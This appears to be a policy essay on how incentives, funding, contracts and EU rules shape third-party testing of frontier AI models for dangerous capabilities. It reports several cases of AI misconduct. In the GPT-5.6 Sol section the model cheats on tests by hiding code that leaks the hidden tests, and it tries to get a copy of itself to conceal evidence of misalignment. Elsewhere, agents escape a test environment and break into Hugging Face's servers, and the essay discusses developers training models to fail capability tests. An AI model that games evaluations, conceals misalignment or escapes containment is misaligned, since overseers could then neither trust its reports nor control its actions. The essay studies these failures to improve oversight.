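If the US government had to test every model first, UK AISI would have less time for testing, even if it eventually received every model. CAISI, the US government's testing body, had a week with Opus 4.5 and another with Opus 4.6. If a developer offers two weeks before a fixed release date and CAISI uses the first, UK AISI has one week left, and a delay of a few days at CAISI would shorten that further.

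On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access without defying the White House. The Straits Times report on the reversal included no comment from either company. Newton-Rex's objection still applies, because UK AISI depends on developers to volunteer their models, and to do so in time for a proper test.

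## Incentives to find or miss a capability

A skilled team with plenty of time may still stop looking too soon if finding a dangerous capability would make trouble for the people involved. Evidence of such a capability can lead to a delayed release, a smaller market or expensive safeguards for the developer, while most of the benefit of preventing harm goes to people outside the company.

### What each party gains or loses

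In-house evaluators generally take the job because they want to find dangerous capabilities, and finding one shows that they are good at it. But it may also delay a product that their colleagues have worked on for months, and the evaluators may own shares in the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a release date. It also describes groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings.

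The manager in charge of the release has more to lose from a positive finding, which means missing a deadline that the whole company knows about. The harm from a missed capability would probably come later, and to strangers. A careful manager might still prefer to learn about the capability before launch than from a newspaper afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that companies that pass rigorous audits can win business from governments and regulated industries. That works only if customers can tell a rigorous test from a superficial one, because otherwise a less careful rival can make the same safety claim for less money.

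External evaluators build their reputations on finding problems, but the developer usually decides who gets access to the next model. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where the researcher Deb Raji listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers AI auditors face. An evaluator's funding and confidentiality terms can add to the pressure to soften a report. Nobody knows how often evaluators do so, and critical evaluators do not always lose access. METR found Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research inadequately supported, and it still had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 that September.

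Staff at a government institute don't depend on a developer for their salaries, and finding a dangerous capability helps to justify their budget. Their weakness is access, because UK AISI cannot make companies provide their models, and a government that wants AI investment may not welcome a public dispute. Outside evaluators of both kinds can also gain attention and money by exaggerating a danger. Exaggeration is less likely than a missed capability to undermine a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, because the developer has a strong incentive to check an alarming result.

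Leading developers have published findings that they would presumably have preferred not to make. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 could help people with basic training to make known weapons, and OpenAI placed Astra at its "Critical" level for cyber capability. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems throughout their use, is therefore too strong about these developers when it concludes from companies' conflicts of interest that self-evaluation is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". It argues that companies design their tests to confirm that a product is ready for launch. But Anthropic and OpenAI could still release their models with safeguards or restrictions, so these cases are weak evidence of what happens when a finding would stop a release altogether.

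### Why evaluators rarely answer for a miss

If an evaluator raises a false alarm, everyone at the company can see who caused the delay. A missed capability may stay unknown for months, until someone uses it, and perhaps even after that. *The Watchtower Imperative* reports that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor accuracy, drift and misuse in the AI systems they use, and only 9 per cent of small firms do. If an attacker used several models, investigators would also have to work out which of them enabled the attack.

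Even if investigators traced the harm to one model, they would have trouble tracing it to one evaluator. Several teams will have tested the model, each under a deadline that someone else set. Elicitation techniques will have improved since then, so every team can say, often truthfully, that nobody could have found the capability with the methods available at the time. The developer will also have released a newer model by then and will have little reason to pay anyone to retest the old one.

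Most known misses came to light because another team tried again. Petrov and Volkov (2025) collected examples in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* for Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported success rates of 5 per cent on one type of memory attack and 24 per cent on a more advanced type. Google's Project Zero raised these to 100 and 76 per cent with straightforward changes to the harness. On another set of hacking tasks, one team reported a success rate of up to 40 per cent with GPT-4o, and a later team reached 92 per cent in five weeks.

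None of this shows that the first teams wanted low scores. Petrov and Volkov suggest that later teams may do better because they know more about using the model, work harder or are lucky. But the tasks in these examples were public, so anyone who doubted the scores could try to beat them. Nobody else can do that when an evaluator uses secret tasks on an unreleased model.

### Why product benchmarks get more effort

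A company may work much harder to get a high score on a coding benchmark it plans to advertise than on a test of whether its model can help with biological weapons. If the model scores ten points lower on the coding benchmark than it could have, a rival may take first place, and the sales staff will ask the engineers why. A low score on the weapons test draws no such complaint, and it allows the release to go ahead.

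The difference should be largest where a dangerous skill has no commercial use. Customers pay for models that can find flaws in software, so a developer will discover much of a model's cyber capability while improving the product. Hardly any legitimate customers pay for help planning a chemical attack. Companies also routinely fine-tune models to make them more useful, yet the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models for its misuse tests.

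A developer can have innocent reasons for treating tests for dangerous capabilities differently from its other capability tests. Dangerous tasks are harder to write and grade, and few people are qualified to work on them. Still, an outsider who wants to know whether the developer tried hard can ask for the token budget, the number of attempts and the engineers' time spent on each kind of test, and ask the developer to explain any large gap.

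### The value of one more week

A small calculation shows how the developer and the public can disagree about whether to continue testing. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability with probability q, and another week of testing would find it, if it exists, with probability r. The week takes effort c. A discovery averts harm H but causes a delay that costs D. The developer would bear only a share s of the harm, through lawsuits or lost customers, for example. (Here q is no longer the chance of a miss, and s is no longer a test score.)

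- The developer gains from the extra week if q·r·(s·H − D) > c.
- The public gains if q·r·(H − D) > c.

With the invented values q = 0.1, r = 0.5, H = 1000, D = 50, s = 0.04 and c = 1, the left-hand side is −0.5 for the developer and 47.5 for the public, against an effort cost of 1. The public would want the test even if it cost many times more. A discovery would save the developer 40 in harm but cost it 50 in delay, so the developer would not want the test even if it were free.

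A developer in this position also does better with weak evaluators than with strong ones. If r rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the value of the week rises to 85.5 for the public but falls to −0.9 for the developer. A higher chance that the model is dangerous has a similar effect, so the developer is most reluctant to test the models most likely to be dangerous.

With these numbers, the developer would benefit from the first week of testing only if it bore more than 7 per cent of the harm. Even then, the developer might stop testing too early. Suppose each further week has the same 50 per cent chance of finding a capability that the earlier weeks missed, and everyone lowers their estimate of q after each week without a discovery.

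| Developer's share of the harm | Weeks of testing worth paying for |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0 |
| 10% | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 100% (the public's view) | 6 |

Most of the improvement comes early. A developer that bears a quarter of the harm would pay for four of the six weeks of testing that the public would want.

Courts can make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks to make OpenAI pay for what it alleges were inadequate safeguards and monitoring. The case concerns an accident during testing, not a missed capability, but it also points to a problem with using liability to encourage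 better testing. The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models that it "knew to be dangerous". If courts punish companies for what they knew, a company may avoid finding out what its models can do. A rule that also punished careless testing would avoid creating that incentive.

Reducing the cost of responding to a discovery would also change the result. If the developer had safeguards ready and could respond at a cost of 10 instead of 50, its left-hand side would be 1.5, and the week would be worth paying for even if the developer still bore 4 per cent of the harm.

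The calculation understates the developer's incentive to test because it leaves out several other motives. Reputation can matter more than lawsuits, especially to a company that sells itself as careful. Many employees would look for a dangerous capability whatever the effect on the share price, and some would resign if their managers told them to stop. A discovery can also help sales, since people who defend networks may value a model that would be dangerous in a hacker's hands.

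Other omitted factors have the opposite effect. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it would bear only a tiny share of the losses from a very large catastrophe. Delaying a model may avert little harm if a rival is about to release a similar one, which weakens the case for testing from everyone's point of view. Tests can also hurt people, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

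Other industries have had auditors with conflicts of interest for much longer. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat on the effects of changing auditors' incentives.

Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, while measuring the pollution properly at a typical textile plant would have cost around $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

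The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced return visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
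- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they put 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading would show compliance without attracting attention. The back-checks found 19 per cent of plants in that band and 59 per cent above the limit.

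The new system made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants where they followed the new rules, so the improvement is unlikely to have come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face severe penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

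Because the researchers introduced the first three parts together, they could not measure the effect of each one. The pollution levels auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. For instance, higher pay without back-checks would let an auditor keep the extra money and carry on as before.

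### What carries over to AI testing

AI evaluators have a similar conflict of interest, because developers mostly choose who tests their models and an evaluator may hope to be invited back. The experiment is good evidence that such a relationship can corrupt reports even where the rules forbid it, and that the same people behave better under different incentives. It is not evidence that AI evaluators falsify results. They are more likely to stop looking for a capability once they have a score that nobody will question, which requires no dishonesty.

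Random assignment would be hard to copy in AI testing. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all doing much the same work. Few organisations can test advanced AI models, and each has its own speciality, so a random draw might assign a biology group to test a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks. An independent body could instead choose from the evaluators qualified for each subject. Duflo and colleagues note that longer assignments may be better where auditors need time to learn about a client. That probably applies to AI, since an evaluator who has worked with a developer's systems before spends less of the access window on set-up.

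Back-checks are more promising, though a second team of AI evaluators could show only that the first score was too low, not that it was high enough. Two laboratories measuring the same smoke, by contrast, can compare their readings with confidence. The chance of a back-check would still give the first team a reason to be thorough, because someone else might discover what they missed. The second team could test after release, when there is less hurry, and an outside body could choose the models at random.

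Evaluators could also earn a bonus when a later team fails to improve much on their score. This would discourage them from either understating or overstating a capability, provided the later team also checked whether the first team's successes were real. The bonus would need adjusting for techniques that did not exist at the time of the first test.

The effect on polluters is the least likely to carry over to AI testing. The regulator in Gujarat could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and about a tenth of the plants that filed audits had lost a utility connection at least once in the year before the study. A developer that faces no penalty for releasing a dangerous model could ignore an accurate report. The study also covered only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

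### Bounties and crowdsourced elicitation

Someone can pay people to find a capability instead of trying to remove evaluators' reasons to miss it. In the calculation above, a freelance evaluator would spend the extra week looking if the prize were more than 20, because the effort costs 1 and the chance of winning is one in twenty. A prize of that size is small compared with the harm. But the developer would not offer it, because it would rather the capability not be found, so a government or a charity would have to fund it.

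Software companies have long paid bounties for security flaws. Stanford HAI said in 2024 that such incentives were not yet in place for general-purpose AI, but some AI developers have since begun to pay bounties. Most of these bounties are for finding ways around a model's safeguards. Palisade Research tried something closer to capability elicitation in March 2025, when it invited teams to enter their AI agents in two hacking contests against people.

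The first contest lasted 48 hours, with 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes. The organisers set the difficulty so that their own older agent would solve about half the challenges. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven agents that took part solved 19. The best agent finished in the top 5 per cent of all teams, and Petrov and Volkov say this significantly exceeded their expectations. If the organisers had relied only on their older agent, they would have underestimated what AI could do.

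The winning entry, CAI, solved 19 challenges using a harness that had taken about 500 hours to develop. Another entrant spent 17 hours and solved the same number, as did Palisade's second agent, which was the ordinary coding tool Claude Code with some instructions about hacking contests. The challenges were too easy to show whether the 500 hours had made any difference. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by CAI's developers, similarly concludes that AI agents seemed to have hit a ceiling on standard challenges of this type, so speed decided the winner.

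The second contest was harder and is better evidence for inviting outsiders. CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished in the top 10 per cent of more than 8,000 teams. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two, because about two-thirds of the challenges required contact with other machines and Palisade had not built its harness for that. Without CAI, the best AI result would have been five. Even 20 probably understates what CAI could do, since its developers stopped actively taking part after three hours, according to *CAI* (2025).

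Relying on volunteers has drawbacks. Palisade invited nine start-ups that specialise in AI hacking, and none accepted. Only two teams entered AI agents in the second contest, and one was Palisade's own. CAI won $750 in the first contest, or $1.50 for each hour of work on its harness. Its developers had already built the harness for wider use, so the prize bought a few hours of their attention and the benefit of that earlier work. A sponsor who needs a new harness to test for an unusual danger would have to pay far more.

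Crowdsourcing is also difficult before release, when a developer wants to keep the model secret. In biology, the tasks themselves may be too dangerous to publish. A sponsor could partly avoid these problems by inviting a few vetted teams to compete in a secure environment, but fewer people would take part.

An unclaimed prize is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because perhaps no skilled person tried to win it. Successful claims also need checking, because paying only for success encourages entrants to exploit faults in the scoring. AI agents do this even without being paid. Prizes are therefore a useful addition to a paid evaluation team, which can be asked to record how hard it tried and where it failed.

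### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and those employees want to keep their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

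OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details, according to the Associated Press account published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to contact with METR.

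Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had received this access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes of doing so. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and believed that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

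Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. The three cases may also be largely unrelated. In addition, Korbak's contact with METR was about an investigation after an accident rather than a test before release.

The effect on other employees may be the same whoever is right. An engineer who has read that a colleague lost his job over how he spoke to METR, and who does not know what the colleague did wrong, will probably be slower to answer METR's next question. In a pre-release test, METR might be asking why the model keeps crashing in its test harness.

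Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify giving METR and other outside evaluators less access. They asked the company to keep chief executive Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would also protect OpenAI, because it could cite the rule an employee had broken.

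## Payment, confidentiality and the right to publish

External evaluators also work under written rules, but most of these are in contracts that outsiders never see. OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts in November 2025, and one classed the terms of the agreement as confidential. Such contracts can limit how hard an evaluator looks for a dangerous capability and can stop the public from hearing about one that the evaluator finds.

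### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator paid more for a reassuring result could increase its income by stopping its tests early. OpenAI, SecureBio and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) all rule out such payments. Evaluators agree much less about whether to accept any money from developers.

METR is funded mainly by donations. It accepts no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. UK AISI is among its funders, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. But METR uses large amounts of free tokens from the developers whose models it tests. OpenAI counts such credits as a form of compensation, so by OpenAI's definition METR accepts some compensation from developers. The tokens may affect a test more than cash would, because if a developer cut METR's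 allowance, METR would have to make fewer or shorter attempts and be more likely to miss a capability.

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and takes no money from others, and discloses this in its public reports. Apollo Research generally asks for the market rate because it wants evaluation to become an established industry that pays its workers fairly. It bars staff with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer, and refuses separate grants and investments from companies it tests. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, charges market rates to avoid subsidising private companies. It limits income from for-profit AI developers to 10 per cent of its revenue, according to its *We are committed to transparency*.

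Even a flat fee can influence an evaluator that hopes for more work. This was the problem when Gujarat's factories chose and paid their own auditors. FAR.AI's limit addresses it, since losing every developer as a client would cost FAR.AI at most a tenth of its revenue. Apollo's published norms include no such limit, and Apollo may since have acquired another conflict of interest. When Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, it also announced a product team that would start with tools for monitoring AI agents, and AI developers are obvious customers for such tools.

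*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Nothing suggests that Apollo has done anything similar, but its norms predate its product team and do not cover sales to developers it tests.

Irregular does not appear to have published its payment terms. Taxpayers fund the British and American government institutes.

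### Methods and test answers

If a contract forbids fine-tuning, internet access or a custom harness, a low score may reflect those restrictions more than the model's capabilities. OpenAI says its outside capability tests are open-ended and evaluators use their own methods. In a Future of Life Institute survey of developers, OpenAI said it capped o3 evaluators' usage, though at a higher level than the public's. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported no limits but would not name its evaluators, and xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests before release.

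After incidents in outside cyber tests in 2026, OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on the scope of tests and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Tighter rules may well prevent accidents but make the tests less realistic.

SecureBio insists on controlling its own methods, analysis and write-up. It asks for snapshots of the model without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was too limited to judge some capability, it says so in its report. These practices build on AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations, and SecureBio has added rules to keep developers from seeing its test answers.

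When a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, the greater risk from leaked answers is that the developer will train the model to fail the tests, rather than train on the answers to inflate its score, as people usually worry. SecureBio therefore forbids companies to train on its tests, withholds the solutions and gives out only summary scores. It also keeps some tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the shared tasks. If a model did much worse on the shared tasks, the developer might have suppressed its ability on them.

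Such a comparison needs many tasks. Suppose there are 100 shared tasks and 50 held-out ones, and the model solves about half of each. The difference between the two scores then has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points, so a gap of ten points could easily be due to chance.

An evaluator that tests a model through an API has to send its questions to the developer's computers. OpenAI offers to retain none of an evaluator's data, but it told the Future of Life Institute that this was not always technically possible before release. An evaluator may then have to either leave out its best private tasks, which weakens the test, or use them and risk that they will no longer be secret when the next model is tested.

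### Who can change or block the report

OpenAI's contract excerpts require outside testers to get written approval before they publish research from their work. The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its definition of confidential information covers unreleased models, their outputs and any work a tester produces with them. Once OpenAI releases a model, a tester can test the public version and write about it freely. But an inability claim is about the version without safeguards, which OpenAI does not normally release, so the results that matter most to the claim stay under OpenAI's control the longest. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model will be long out of date.

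METR's publication terms have improved since 2023. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and, according to *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. By August 2025 it could publish a report on GPT-5 after OpenAI had reviewed it. Lucas Sato of METR later said the material cut from the report included details of a checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

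METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and saw a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But each could redact its own non-public information, or leave the study silently at any point before approving the use of that information. METR noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

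METR also acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies had influenced its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but its admission is good evidence that an evaluator can soften a report even when it takes no money from developers and they have no veto.

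Readers can't tell from a published report whether the developer has suppressed others. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that each evaluator would have a 30 per cent chance of missing it. If the developer hired only one evaluator, a reassuring report lowers the chance that the model has the capability to 23 per cent. But suppose the developer hired three, whose misses are independent, and let only one reassuring report be published. If the model has the capability, at least one of the three will miss it about 66 per cent of the time, so the report lowers the chance only to 40 per cent. A developer could prevent this doubt by naming its evaluators before they start, because readers would then notice a missing report.

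Publishing through the developer's system card gives an evaluator even less control. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what goes into its cards, though it shows evaluators its summaries of their work first. When the results are suitable for the public, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

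| Evaluator | Money from developers | Publication of results from unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but free access and tokens | OpenAI had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol; no company could veto the pilot study |
| SecureBio | Covers the cost of some tests | Publishes its own reports after developers have pointed out business secrets |
| Apollo Research | Generally the market rate | OpenAI reviewed its report on o1 |
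| FAR.AI | Market rate where practical, up to 10 per cent of revenue | Often unable to comment |
| Irregular | Apparently unpublished | OpenAI reviewed its report on GPT-5 |

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR again needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI's communications and legal staff would check for confidential information and not interfere with METR's judgements about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone after their review. But it told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned them not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

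METR's main measurement, the model's estimated time horizon, also depended on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. On Time Horizon 1.1, its suite of software tasks, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In the interim submissions of some runs, the model hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
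|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given; the estimate is beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model can't do the task honestly, though it may be able to. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving these runs out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which made the confidence interval very wide. METR also thought the wording of its prompts and tasks could affect how often the model cheated. Its standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gives the lowest of the three figures and is therefore the least cautious basis for claiming that a model lacks a capability.

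METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared.

The contract became more important because the measurement failed. METR had to rely on evidence from OpenAI, and OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public evidence it had supplied. There is no sign that OpenAI wanted to, but METR's conclusion about the model's capabilities was favourable, so the episode gives little idea of what the company would do with an unfavourable one.

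METR learned things under this agreement that an ordinary user could not have discovered. OpenAI told it about internal incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour. But if later models appeared to behave better, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It said a traditional pre-release test could not determine whether they had, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

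### A common fund for evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimated in July 2025 at about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would need a record of good work and strong security, and would switch developers after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

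The fund would end the direct commercial tie between evaluator and developer, and its income would grow with the industry. Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support the field. That is no longer true of METR, the field's best-known member, which raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A small group that tests models for chemical weapons capabilities may find it much harder to attract donors.

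Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that competitors that pool money can run into antitrust law, and hope that an independent administrator would deal with this. But they also want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to recruit the founding members and provide the first money, which could give developers a large say in the rules. Basing contributions on capital spending would favour companies that rent their computing power. A single fund could also become too powerful, because an evaluator that fell out with it might lose all its clients, rather than the one it would lose by falling out with a single developer.

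Apollo Research prefers direct payment at market rates for now, though it accepts other mechanisms may be promising once the field matures. Rotating evaluators would also take more time, because each new evaluator would have to learn the developer's systems.

The most serious objection to a central fund is that developers would still control access. METR takes no money from them, yet it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and it held back unflattering claims about companies in its pilot study. Koivula and Tlaie accept that evaluators need sufficient access as well as funding. The Gujarat scheme likewise combined a central fund with random assignment and repeat measurements. A fund for AI testing would do more good if companies that joined had to accept a standard contract that guaranteed a minimum level of access and gave them no veto over conclusions.

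### What confidentiality buys

Developers would share very few secrets with evaluators if they expected all of them to be published. METR therefore thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence, and reasonable for them to check reports for accidental leaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) also calls for confidentiality agreements, but recommends giving evaluators only the minimum information they need. Apollo Research, by contrast, argues that meaningful testing requires evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees.

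An evaluator can have confidential access and still publish critical findings. In 2026, according to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. Later, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. METR reported publicly that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, though neither was a test for dangerous capabilities before a release. METR had also seen non-public material when it criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

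Some secrecy also protects the public. SecureBio withholds biological details that could help someone cause harm, and few people would object to that.

Confidentiality can also prevent the outsiders best placed to correct a company's misleading safety claim from doing so. METR's policy requires staff to base any comment about a developer on public information only. It also warns them against confirming that METR has no access to a model, since others could then work out by elimination which models it does have. FAR.AI often cannot discuss its results from unreleased models either, but it refuses any agreement that would limit its freedom to comment on public ones, and has turned down contracts that restricted its rights.

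Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that confidential access reduces an evaluator's chance of missing it from six in ten to two in ten. If the evaluator finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability falls to 17 per cent, compared with 38 per cent after the shallower test. If the model does have the capability, the evaluator with confidential access will find it eight times in ten, but a developer that can withhold the report need not tell anyone else.

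Developers can protect their secrets without controlling an evaluator's conclusions. Under SecureBio's terms, a developer may identify confidential business information for removal but may not hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio then states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the redactions in the public version. Readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement about material they cannot see, but they know that something is missing and whether the evaluator thinks it matters.

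OpenAI's published contract excerpts make everything an evaluator produces with an unreleased model confidential, and it is unclear how SecureBio's terms fit with them. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, so it may have negotiated a different agreement. Other evaluators could ask for a clause, signed before testing begins, stating that the scores and the conclusion are not confidential.

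## Minimum standards for time, staffing and independence

With a common minimum standard, evaluators would not have to negotiate testing time, staff and publication rights with a company they hope to work with again. The European Union has come closest to setting one, while American law mostly requires developers to disclose what testing they did.

### The Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons of mass destruction and large cyber attacks. Developers can show that they comply by signing the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) or in some other way. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models account for nearly all the published testing times, signed the code in 2025.

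The Code's rule on elicitation is close to the effort premise. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing. To comply, a developer therefore has to compare its evaluators with the people who might misuse the model, not just show that the evaluators worked hard. The Code gives no method for making this comparison.

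The rules on people and resources apply to in-house and external teams alike.

| Subject | What evaluators must have | How exact the rule is |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Technical skill combined with knowledge of the danger | Gives examples: a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in the field |
| Access | The versions with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the chain of thought and the model's internal workings | Depends on the risk and the method |
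| Time | Enough to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse the tests | Gives an example: at least 20 business days for most risks and methods |
| Computing | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and reruns | No figure |
| Staff | Adequate numbers, with engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower scores | No figure |

The staffing rule is the weakest. A developer may rely on an external evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff, and an evaluator that wants the contract has a reason to give that assurance.

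The time rule is firmer, but it is still open to interpretation. The 20 days are an example of an appropriate period, and they cover designing the tests as well as running them. A developer could therefore argue that days an evaluator spent preparing before it received the model count towards the total. A separate minimum for days of access to the model would prevent this.

Where the figures are public, external evaluators have mostly had between three and fifteen working days for their evaluations. A simple calculation can illustrate how much the difference might matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI model has a dangerous capability, and each five days of testing has a 50% chance of finding it if earlier testing missed it. Suppose also that set-up and report-writing take four days, unless the evaluators did all that work in advance.

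| Working days of access | Chance the model has the capability after an unprepared team finds nothing | Same, for a fully prepared team |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 30% | 20% |
| 15 | 18% | 11% |
| 20 | 10% | 6% |

In this example, an unprepared team with three days never gets to test anything, and a prepared team with 15 days does about as well as an unprepared one with 20. Real testing progresses less evenly than in the example, and 20 days may be too few for a worrying model, since UK AISI's full sequence of tests could take more than a month.

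### When a developer must use outsiders

The Code of Practice requires a developer to have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. So an outside study of automated AI research would not satisfy the requirement for cyber attacks. The developer needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their test questions and the model's answers.

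An independent evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, and must be free from its control when reaching conclusions. Some evaluators' current arrangements may not meet this standard. An evaluator that charges a developer for a single test may not depend on the fee, but one that earns half its income from that developer probably depends on it. METR was free to reach its own conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI could have stopped it from publishing some of them.

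The Code has two exemptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already been through a full risk assessment. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any difference that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on a set of quick benchmarks, within a "negligible margin of error".

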